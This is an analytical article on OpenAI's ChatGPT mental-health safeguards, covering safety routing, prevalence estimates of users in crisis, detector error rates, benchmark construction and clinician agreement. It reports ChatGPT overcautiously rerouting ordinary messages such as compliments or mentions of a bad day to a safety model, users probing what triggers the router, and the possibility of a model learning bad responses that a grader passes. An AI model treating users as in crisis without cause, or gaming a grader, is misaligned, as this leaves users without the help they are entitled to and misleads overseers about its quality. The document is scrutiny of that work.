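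OpenAI's safety researchers told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times that the idea came out of the study with MIT. The researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, and three employees recalled that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI set the idea aside for months, until reports emerged that some users had fared badly.

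The colleagues were right that the study could not show that long use caused harm. But OpenAI didn't need strong evidence to try a reminder that barely inconveniences users, who can dismiss it with one click. Because it is so easy to dismiss, the reminder may also do little for people who use ChatGPT compulsively. OpenAI has not disclosed how long a session must last before the reminder appears or how many people stop when they see it.

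Under an older safeguard, ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an online directory of helplines elsewhere. In August, OpenAI planned to add more local services and one-click access to emergency services, and in October it reported that it had expanded access to hotlines. At least as of August, it did not report users at risk of self-harm to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

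### Safety routing and the objections to it

Safety routing sends a sensitive message to a different model from the one the user was talking to. OpenAI announced it on 2 September 2025, with "acute distress" as its example. It builds on a router that already chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model depending on the conversation.

OpenAI said it prefers reasoning models because it trains them with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model safety rules and has it reason about them before answering. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to trick. Routing also protects people who avoid the default model. Many of ChatGPT's most devoted users preferred GPT-4o, which OpenAI admitted had sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency.

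By the end of September, the system covered more than acute distress. In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), Turley wrote that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the system decides message by message and the switch is temporary. For example, a user who mentions a bereavement might get an answer from the safer model, then one from the model they had chosen when they ask for a recipe.

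Users tried to work out what made ChatGPT switch models. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user named Lex asked ChatGPT to distil its last reply, and the selected model answered. When Lex added "That's amazing" and addressed the chatbot as "Nexus", a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" answered instead. Lex took this as proof that personal language triggers the router, but a single pair of messages can't prove that, particularly as the praise and the name were added together. Still, The Decoder reported that other users had similar results, and a request to shorten a text is very different from a message showing acute distress.

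Paying customers objected that OpenAI was overriding their choice of model without telling them. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quoted one customer who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off.

Others felt that OpenAI was treating them as ill. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's Reddit question session about GPT-5.1 drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. People described model switches after they had complained about work, written affectionately or played out a fight in Dungeons & Dragons. One accused the company of "discriminating against mentally ill & neurodivergent users" who were safe and wanted somewhere to vent. Reddit's most active users don't represent all ChatGPT users, but some of them relied on it to cope with stress, so their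 objection is hard to dismiss.

Turley replied that OpenAI wanted answers to follow the Model Spec, and that the company already switched models in a similar way when a question needed more thought. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. At the Reddit session, OpenAI's staff answered only a small fraction of the questions and promised to work on the feedback.

Turley's comparison doesn't fully address the complaint, because a person with a hard mathematics problem usually welcomes a more capable model, while these users got a model they had deliberately avoided. Naming the model on request also helps only users who suspect a switch. OpenAI could have labelled every rerouted answer from the start with little effort, and by the time of the Reddit session users were reporting a label on some of them.

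Whether people should be able to turn routing off is a harder question. Someone in a manic episode may feel better than ever and see no need for a cautious model, and someone deeply attached to GPT-4o would probably be among the first to opt out. That is a good reason to override the user's choice in real emergencies, but a much weaker reason to do so when someone gives a compliment or mentions a bad day at work. OpenAI has not published how often the router switches models for messages like these.

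## How many users show signs of crisis or dependence

OpenAI also used its taxonomies to estimate how common these sensitive conversations are. In its October report, it gave the share of ChatGPT users in a given week who show possible signs of each problem, and the share of all messages that contain such signs.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
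|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI's suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its figure for messages also covers suicidal thoughts in general and implicit signs, such as a hint that someone would rather not be alive. OpenAI did not publish the share of users who meet the broader definition, but it would presumably be higher than 0.15%.

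OpenAI's report gives percentages but not numbers of users. The 800 million figure comes from Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who told a developer conference in early October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

The three groups can overlap, because one person can write about suicide and also be very attached to ChatGPT. Adding the rows gives almost 3 million people, which is too high if anyone belongs to more than one group. If OpenAI's estimates are correct, the true total is between 1.2 million and 3 million.

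### Whether newer figures exist

The October 2025 percentages still seem to be the latest. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months to a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new user count of more than 900 million a week, but no new percentages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls high-risk cases "rare" without giving a rate.

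Journalists have therefore combined the old percentages with the new user count. In August 2026, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the number of people expressing suicidal plans or intent at over 1.35 million a week, which is 0.15% of 900 million users. This estimate assumes the rate stayed the same while OpenAI replaced its default model and gained 100 million users.

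OpenAI has also released MentalHealthBench, a test set of 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3% are emergencies. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the benchmark's creators warn that its mix of topics does not match how often they come up in ChatGPT, so the 28.3% is not an estimate of how common emergencies are in real use.

### Why rare events are hard to count

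OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so uncommon that "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the results significantly. It also described a trade-off between precision and recall. A detector that flags anything faintly worrying catches most real cases (high recall), but many of its flags are wrong (low precision). One that flags only blatant cases produces fewer false positives but misses more real cases. OpenAI said it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall.

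When a condition is rare, a detector can be accurate about almost everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 7 in every 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector with 95% recall will find 6.65 of them on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,993 users, or about 100 people, then only about 7 of the 107 people it flags are true cases, and its precision is about 6%.

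If OpenAI had used this detector and published the raw count, it would have reported signs of psychosis or mania in 1.07% of users, or about 8.5 million people, instead of 560,000. The published figure is too low to include anything close to 1% of users flagged by mistake. OpenAI has not said whether its detector makes far fewer false alarms than this one or its staff corrected the raw count, perhaps by checking a sample of the flagged conversations.

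Even a much better detector leaves a lot of uncertainty. Let f be the share of users flagged, r the recall, q the false-positive rate (the share of unaffected users wrongly flagged) and p the true share. Then

f = r × p + q × (1 − p), and so p = (f − q) / (r − q).

If 0.07% is an uncorrected count, the true figure depends heavily on error rates that OpenAI has not published. The error rates in this table are invented:

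| Recall | False-positive rate | True share of users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 170,000 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 510,000 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 960,000 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.14% | 1.1 million |

In the first two rows, the false-positive rate differs by only 4 users in 10,000, but the number of true cases triples. The last two rows show that a detector with few false alarms may still miss half of the true cases. If OpenAI did correct its count, the uncertainty would depend on how many conversations its staff checked and how reliably they judged them. OpenAI has not published that information either.

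A detector could flag people who are not ill, such as a novelist writing a paranoid narrator or a woman asking about her brother's delusions. It could also miss a man in the early stages of mania whose messages look merely enthusiastic.

The message figures give some reason to think that the flags are not just random errors. Gizmodo calculated that 0.01% of messages is 1.8 million a week, based on OpenAI's count of about 18 billion. The average user sends only about 22 messages a week, so that many random flags would have fallen on about 1.8 million different people. OpenAI's estimate is 560,000 users, or roughly three flagged messages each. If OpenAI counted users and messages by the same rule, the detector is flagging the same people repeatedly. Some of them could still be false positives, such as people writing fiction.

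Other researchers do publish error rates for this kind of work. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in BMJ Mental Health, describes a method that picked out 332 mental health conversations from a public test set. Checked against human reviewers' judgments, the method had a recall of 98% and no false positives. Its task was easier, though, because it only had to recognize that a conversation was about mental health, not that a person was in crisis.

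OpenAI would need a large sample to show that a detector's false-positive rate is low enough for its purpose. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless conversations could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 3%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.05%, OpenAI would need about 6,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. Reviewing that many would be a lot of work for clinicians, but feasible for a company of OpenAI's size.

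OpenAI may now have better evidence on the precision of its self-harm detection. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that can alert a person the user has chosen, but only after trained staff have reviewed the automated flag. The share of flags that reviewers reject would show how often the detector's flags are wrong in these cases, but OpenAI did not include it in the announcement.

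### Possible signs are not diagnoses

OpenAI's detector uses only the text of conversations, while a clinician who suspects psychosis can also ask how long the experiences have lasted, whether the person has taken drugs, and what the family has noticed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, repeats the estimate of 560,000 people but notes that it is impossible to tell whether they have psychosis or delusions associated with AI. It concludes that the scale of the problem "remains unclear".

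Several news reports made the numbers sound more definite than they are. Futurism's *By the Numbers* linked the 560,000 to "AI psychosis", a popular name for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen with heavy chatbot use, but OpenAI had not estimated how many of these people became ill that way. It also said that 2.4 million people confided suicidal thoughts, although 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only psychosis and mania.

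In the same article, Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies young adults' use of technology, pointed out that even 0.07% can be quite a few people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. That is a good reason for OpenAI to care how ChatGPT responds to these people, whatever caused their symptoms.

### How many people ChatGPT has harmed

Many of the people in OpenAI's estimates would have been unwell without ChatGPT. About 1 in 250 people have a psychotic illness at any given time. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled the general population, about 3.2 million of them would have one, several times the number OpenAI estimated. The 0.07% figure would therefore be unsurprising even if ChatGPT had never made anyone ill, but ChatGPT could also have made thousands of people worse, because the estimate doesn't measure causes.

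Medical records are a more direct way to look for harm. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. ChatGPT was the chatbot recorded in 15 of these cases.

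The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. But 17 of the patients were in their first psychotic episode, when it can be hard to establish whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the figures measure such different things that agreement would mean little. Their Vanderbilt figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose clinicians recorded harm involving a chatbot over more than three years. OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of all users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt figure is also probably too low, because the researchers could find only cases where a clinician knew about the chatbot and recorded it.

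Clinicians may not learn what their patients tell ChatGPT. Hawaii Public Radio reported on Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, in conversations that run to nearly 1,800 pages, but her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told the broadcaster that many people don't turn to others because they feel they are a burden, and that a free, non-judgmental chatbot appeals to them. If so, some of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate may have no medical record showing that they are at risk.

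Some researchers have nonetheless used OpenAI's percentages to estimate harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the 0.15% to American users of all the main AI chatbots and combines it with an estimate of how often ChatGPT's responses are undesirable. The result can give a rough idea of scale, but it assumes that Americans resemble ChatGPT's users worldwide and that users of other chatbots resemble ChatGPT's. The paper also repeats OpenAI's warning about small differences in measurement.

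### Weekly estimates and yearly illness rates

The 0.15% figure is not directly comparable with surveys of suicidal thinking, which produce much higher figures. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a survey in which 5.2% of American adults, about 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide in a year. The difference does not mean that ChatGPT's users are less troubled than other people, because respondents answered a direct question about their thoughts over a whole year, while OpenAI counted people who happened to tell ChatGPT about a plan or intention within one week.

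Converting the weekly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people reappear. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs every week, and 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week. The survey's 5.2% lies within that range, so we can't tell from the weekly figure whether suicidal planning or intent is more or less common among ChatGPT's users over a year than suicidal thoughts are among American adults.

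### Comparisons with March 2025 and with later years

The emotional attachment figure is far smaller than the share of ordinary voice users who called ChatGPT a friend in the March survey, which was about a third. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not mean that attachment fell between the two reports. Phang and colleagues studied only voice users and looked for fairly ordinary signs of emotion. OpenAI's October estimate covers all ChatGPT users and is meant to identify attachment that has become a concern, which most people who call ChatGPT a friend would not show.

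The two studies also counted different things. The March classifiers measured the share of conversations with a cue, while the October estimate counts a person once if they show signs at any point in the week. If someone has 20 conversations a week and each has a 1% chance of containing a cue, they have about an 18% chance of being counted as a user with a cue that week. Counting users therefore often gives a higher percentage than counting conversations, so the low October figure probably reflects a stricter definition and a broader group of users.

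OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as it refines its taxonomies and methods and as its users' behaviour changes, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. For example, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that ChatGPT could take account of warning signs spread across separate conversations. If OpenAI also counted users this way, the share with signs of suicidal intent could rise even if what users wrote had not changed.

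A fall in the reported rate would be just as ambiguous. If OpenAI reported next year that only 0.10% of users showed heightened attachment, the cause might be better responses, a narrower definition, or the departure of attached users who disliked the new models. OpenAI could check whether the definition was responsible by running the old and new detectors on the same sample of conversations and publishing both results. To find out whether attached users had recovered or left, it would have to follow the same people over time, as it did with power users for the March study.

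## How much the October 2025 update changed responses

OpenAI's main figure, a 65 to 80% fall in undesired responses, comes from estimates of real use. OpenAI also asked clinicians to rate responses and ran automated tests on difficult conversations, and got quite different numbers. In the table, "mental health" covers psychosis, mania and delusions.

| Evidence | Baseline | Mental health | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
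|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic: fall in undesired responses | August version | 65% | 65% (estimate) | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses | GPT-4o | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
| Automated tests: share of responses that comply | August version | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The October version did better in every comparison, but the size of the improvement is harder to establish because the comparisons differ in baselines, conversations and units.

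### Relative and absolute changes

The automated tests look the most impressive partly because OpenAI reported them as success rates and everything else as failures. The failure rate on the mental health test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The reductions were 61% for suicide and self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. The suicide and self-harm reduction is close to the estimate from real traffic, but the other two are still well above theirs.

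For mental health, undesired responses in real traffic fell by 65% from an unpublished starting rate. The score in the automated test rose from 27% to 92%, which is coincidentally a change of 65 percentage points.

OpenAI also cautioned that the test's error rates don't represent average ChatGPT traffic, because it chose conversations that were likely to elicit undesired responses. The August version's 73% failure rate in conversations involving apparent psychosis applies only to those selected cases.

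### What the traffic estimates leave out

The traffic figures are the closest to what users experienced, but OpenAI disclosed the least about them. If the August version responded badly to 10% of the roughly 1.8 million weekly messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% cut would reduce bad responses from 180,000 to 63,000 a week. If the starting rate was only 1%, they would fall from 18,000 to 6,300. OpenAI would report a 65% reduction in both cases, although the number of people affected would differ tenfold.

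In *Moral hazard*, a New York Times opinion piece reprinted by DT Next, former OpenAI product safety lead Steven Adler objected that the company had omitted historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. This is a little harsh, since the traffic figures do compare October with August. But Adler is right that outsiders can't follow a trend from percentage reductions alone. They would need the rates themselves, published regularly and measured the same way.

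OpenAI attributed the estimated improvement in responses about suicide and self-harm to both the retrained model and "additional safeguards" that it introduced over the same period. If these safeguards included safety routing, some of the improvement came from sending people to a different model, and the estimate overstates the effect of retraining.

OpenAI also didn't say whether it had run the two versions side by side or compared October's conversations with August's. Users and their problems change over two months, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published that November, describes similar measurements taken during A/B tests, in which some users get a new model while others keep the old one. OpenAI gave no error bars for the October estimates, but it warned that those for the A/B tests were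 wide because undesired responses are so rare and the tests were relatively small.

Grading errors could make the update's improvement look smaller or larger than it was. For example, if the true rate of undesired responses fell from 10% to 2%, an 80% cut, but the grader also wrongly failed 2% of good responses, the measured rate would fall from 11.8% to about 4%, a cut of only 66%. This happens because random false alarms add a similar amount to both rates. The measured improvement would instead be too large if the new model had learned to write bad responses that the grader passes.

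### What the system card adds

In its system card addendum, OpenAI gave the automated results as not_unsafe scores, the share of responses that a grader finds free of disallowed content. The mental health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 and the emotional reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976. These are evidently the same results that the October report gave as increases from 27% to 92% and from 50% to 97%, with the extra decimals dropped instead of rounded.

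OpenAI described the same 92% of responses as "compliant with our desired behaviors" in the report and as containing nothing its policy disallows in the card. The card's description is more cautious and better to use, because a response can be bland, badly timed or useless to a frightened person without containing anything disallowed.

The report's suicide figures don't match any row in the card. The card has two self-harm tests: "intent", where the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and "instructions", where it rose from 0.805 to 0.890. No weighted average of the two could equal the report's 77%, because the August version scored above 0.80 on both. The report refers to "new automated evaluations" of suicide and self-harm, but the card marks only mental health and emotional reliance as new, so the 77% and 91% figures probably come from a separate test that OpenAI left out of the card.

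When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November, it published fresh scores for the August and October versions:

| Test | Published in October: August to October version | Published in November: August to October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 to 0.926 | 0.251 to 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 to 0.976 | 0.688 to 0.986 |
| Self-harm (intent) | 0.874 to 0.933 | 0.893 to 0.893 |
| Self-harm (instructions) | 0.805 to 0.890 | 0.858 to 0.943 |
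| Extremism | 0.933 to 0.925 | 0.922 to 0.978 |

The large gains in mental health and emotional reliance remained, but the gain in self-harm (intent) disappeared. The August version also scored 18 points higher on emotional reliance, although the model hadn't changed. With about 1,000 conversations, chance would normally move such a score by no more than 3 or 4 points, so OpenAI must have changed the conversations, the grader or the policy. It had warned that the new tests "may evolve over time", but didn't describe what had changed. A difference of a few points on any of these tests therefore means little.

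Outsiders can't investigate further, because OpenAI has not released the tests. Willison was frustrated that the November card contained "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests cover beyond the names of the categories.

### Tests built from older models' failures

OpenAI builds its tests around existing models' failures. This is a sensible way to find problems for engineers to fix, because a test that every model passes can't show progress. But it also gives a new model an advantage over the old ones, even if the new model is no better overall.

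If an old model and a new one each mishandle 200 of the same 1,000 conversations, and their weaknesses are unrelated, both will mishandle only about 40 of the same ones. Tested on just the old model's 200 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 80%, even though both would score 80% on the full 1,000.

Jason Phang, the lead author of the March platform study, had worked on this problem four years earlier. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models in turn to remove the easy questions from standard tests of reading and common sense, then tested all the models on the rest. Scores generally fell, but much further when the tested model shared its base with the model used for filtering. The ranking of the models also depended on which one did the filtering. The filtered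 tests contained a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons came to depend on the most disputed answers.

The same thing could easily have happened to OpenAI's tests. The older self-harm tests offer a hint of how much, though nobody outside the company can measure it. OpenAI built them around failures too, but they already existed when the August version launched, so that version's failures probably influenced them less. In the October card, failures fell by 47% and 44% on those tests, compared with 90% on mental health and 95% on emotional reliance. Selection could explain part of that difference. Another explanation is that OpenAI had trained its models on self-harm since 2023 and had already made the easier improvements.

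The tests are also unusual in that they are typically very long conversations that already contain undesired responses from past models, according to OpenAI's November card. A tester might insert several messages in which an older ChatGPT agrees that the user's neighbours are spies, then check whether the new model agrees too. This is a hard test because language models tend to continue in the style of earlier messages. A new user of the October version would rarely be in this situation, because that version would have written the earlier messages itself, probably better. But someone who returned to a months-old conversation after the update would be, and such people may be among those most at risk.

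### Training and grading with the same guide

Because OpenAI trained and graded the model with the same taxonomies, a high score mainly shows that the model learned what OpenAI wanted.

In the card's table, the scores for the targeted categories rose most, mental health by 65 points and emotional reliance by 47. No other category rose by more than 13. Most of the others also rose, including some unrelated to distress, such as personal data and sexual exploitation. The October version also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) somewhat better. OpenAI must have changed more than the model's handling of sensitive conversations, or the training must have had wider effects than its purpose suggests.

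OpenAI published no test of the opposite error, in which ChatGPT treats someone as ill or suicidal who is neither. The mental health test contains only situations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, so a model could do very well on it even if it gave crisis numbers to every user who mentioned a bad day. Users' complaints about safety routing suggest that this error occurs and bothers people, so the lack of published results on it is a serious gap.

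### What the clinicians' ratings add

The clinicians' ratings are the best protection against both problems because they come from human experts rather than a grader applying OpenAI's guide. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired ones from the October version than from GPT-4o. A model that had only learned to score well with a grader would be unlikely to improve this much in the clinicians' ratings.

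OpenAI didn't disclose whether the clinicians who rated the responses knew which model had written each one. For this comparison, it also reported only the relative cuts in undesired responses, not their rates. A 39% cut leaves 61 of every 100 undesired responses, which supports Platformer's conclusion that OpenAI "still has a ways to go". But without the rates, readers can't tell whether those 61 remain out of 200 responses or 2,000.

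The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, so n appears to count responses rather than conversations or clinicians. If half of the 677 mental health responses came from each model, and clinicians disliked half of GPT-4o's, the margin of error would put the 39% reduction anywhere from about 26% to 50%. If they disliked a smaller share of GPT-4o's responses, that range would be wider. The differences between the three areas could be due to chance, so they don't justify concluding that the update improved responses about suicide more than those about emotional reliance.

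These reductions are much smaller than those in real traffic, and the different baseline probably doesn't fully explain the gap. If both sets of figures held for the same conversations, the August version would have given undesired responses 37% more often than GPT-4o on suicide, 74% more often on mental health, and almost three times as often on emotional reliance. Yet in August OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement over GPT-4o in this area. More likely, the clinicians saw harder conversations or judged responses by a different standard than the grader did.

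### How well the clinicians agreed

OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of responses and described this as "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who labeled responses by tossing coins would agree half the time.

Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa. If pₒ is the observed agreement and p꜀ is the agreement expected by chance, then

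κ = (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If clinicians rated half of the responses desirable, chance agreement would be 0.5. Kappa would then be (0.71 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.42 at the lower end of OpenAI's range and (0.77 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.54 at the upper end, or about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

An uneven split between approval and disapproval lowers kappa, because two people who both approve of most responses will often agree by chance. If each approves of 80% of responses at random, they will both approve of 64% and both disapprove of 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance alone. The table gives kappa for three possible splits.

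| Share rated desirable | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give an example from veterinary medicine in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed in 88% of cases on whether the dog was fit for breeding. Nearly all the dogs passed, so kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that about half passed but kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. They advise against comparing kappas from studies whose cases are split differently between categories.

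OpenAI published neither the split nor a kappa. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) applies a common scale to a related measure, and on that scale "fair" means 0.40 to 0.59. A value in that range would fit a fairly even split. Other scales use "fair" for lower values.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier medical test. They found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so they agreed on 77.5%, almost the same as the best figure in OpenAI's October report. However, 77% of the labels were positive, which makes agreement by chance more likely. If each case is treated as having two physician ratings, which was typical, chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, and kappa is about 0.36.

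#### Why experts disagree

Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, accounted for 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench labels. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. If the same holds for mental health, OpenAI could improve agreement somewhat by showing raters more of the conversation or telling them more about the user's situation.

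Psychiatrists may differ more in their basic approach. Jafari and colleagues asked three of them to rate 360 responses from four models, including GPT-5, after a 90-minute training session. Inter-rater reliability was poor on all eight criteria, and the psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide, self-harm and psychosis than about most other subjects. One gave high marks for respecting boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave 2 out of 5 to 96% of the responses that the more lenient one had given 4. Both positions are defensible, so averaging more ratings would not settle which one a model should follow.

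A detailed scoring guide can produce much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used a 30-item form to rate 90 simulated conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. An AI grader using the same form had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus. The clinicians had trained together and all worked for Spring Health, which developed the form. Their agreement shows that people can apply the form consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might object to what is on it.

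#### What this means for a score of 92 or 97%

The agreement figures imply that at least 11.5% of the clinicians' ratings were "undesirable". Clinicians disagreed with each other on 23 to 29% of responses, and in each disagreement one of them had rated the response undesirable. Any responses that both clinicians rated undesirable would raise the percentage further.

Those ratings cover both models. If each model wrote half of the responses, the 42% cut on emotional reliance implies that clinicians disliked at least 8% of the October version's responses. The true share is almost certainly higher, because clinicians must have agreed that some responses were bad. The automated test failed only about 3% of the October version's responses. It used different, perhaps easier, conversations, but its 97% pass rate probably still overstates the share of responses clinicians would approve of.

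A good grader cannot remove this uncertainty. In HealthBench, the AI grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, but the grader and any given physician still regularly reached different verdicts. A score of 97% means that the responses nearly always satisfied one interpretation of one policy. Other equally qualified experts could have written a policy under which many borderline responses would fail.

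Disagreement among the clinicians could also have made their ratings understate the update's effect. If undesired responses actually fell from 50% to 15%, a 70% reduction, and each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, their ratings would show a fall from 50% to 25.5%, a reduction of only 49%. Two such clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, near the middle of OpenAI's range. This could explain much of the gap between the clinicians' results and the traffic estimates, but only if the errors were random. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the psychiatrists disagreed in consistent ways.

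### Long conversations

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's safeguards still weakened in long conversations by creating a new set of conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". It also reported that the October version was safer when users in long conversations asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and that its performance in these cases held up better as the conversation went on.

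Testing long conversations addresses the right problem, since the best-known cases involve months of messages rather than a single question. But OpenAI did not define "reliability" or say how long the conversations were. If 95% is the chance that any one response is acceptable, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 responses has a 36% chance of containing no failures. If 95% is the share of entire conversations without a failure, the result is far better. OpenAI also gave no number for the August version, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

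### Small losses elsewhere

OpenAI checked whether the update had made the model worse in other areas and found a few small losses. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers, the October version answered 44% correctly, down from 46% for the August version. Its hallucination rate, here the share of questions to which it gave a false answer, rose from 49% to 52%. That is about 120 more false answers, probably too many to be chance. Correct and false answers together rose from 95% to 96% of questions, so the October version seems to have declined to answer slightly less often.

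This is a small drawback for most users, and the retraining may not have caused it. The connection to sensitive conversations is also unclear, because OpenAI may have made other changes between August and October.

The score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925, but this was probably noise, because the October version clearly outscored the August version in the new results OpenAI published in November. Scores on two image tests, for illicit activity and attack planning, fell by half a percentage point or less, and these losses also disappeared in November. The score for images related to self-harm did not change in October, but in the November results it was slightly lower for the October version (0.975) than for the August version (0.983). All of these differences are too small to matter much.

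### What OpenAI did not measure

None of these results shows whether users fared better, since that doesn't depend only on the quality of ChatGPT's responses.

OpenAI could have measured how the update affected users by surveying them during a gradual launch. It often gives a new model to some users before others, and it could have invited a random sample of each group, with their consent, to answer the March trial's questionnaires a month later. Deliberately keeping people in crisis on a worse model would be unethical, but this comparison wouldn't require it, because a gradual launch leaves some users on the old version for a while anyway.

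Severe outcomes would be much harder to study, because they are rare and OpenAI often wouldn't learn of them. Emotional reliance is a more practical place to start, because users can report on their own relationships and obligations. OpenAI could ask heavily attached users how often they had seen friends in the past week, then ask again after the update. An 80% fall in undesired responses would be much better news if those users were also seeing friends more often.

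## Later models and safeguards

OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's default model every few months, so the next release could have undone the October 2025 improvement. Partly for this reason, OpenAI committed that month to testing every new model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm.

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was the first model to go through the expanded tests. It came in an Instant version, which usually answers at once, and a Thinking version, which reasons at more length first. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 on mental health and 0.945 on emotional reliance, down from the October version's 0.944 and 0.986. OpenAI called both declines slight. They look larger as failure rates, which doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and roughly quadrupled on emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The new model still did far better than the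 August version and kept most of October's gain on these tests.

The Thinking models did much worse on mental health, with GPT-5 Thinking scoring 0.466 and GPT-5.1 Thinking 0.684. OpenAI had introduced safety routing because it said reasoning models follow its rules more consistently. GPT-5 Thinking did beat the August version of the default model, which scored 0.251, but the default model was well ahead after the October update. If the router kept sending distressed people to GPT-5 Thinking after that, they were getting a model that failed this test about half the time. A label that one user saw in September suggests that OpenAI may have been using a specially trained model instead.

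### How offline tests and online measurements can disagree

The scores above come from offline evaluations, the automated tests on difficult conversations. OpenAI also made online measurements during GPT-5.1's A/B tests.

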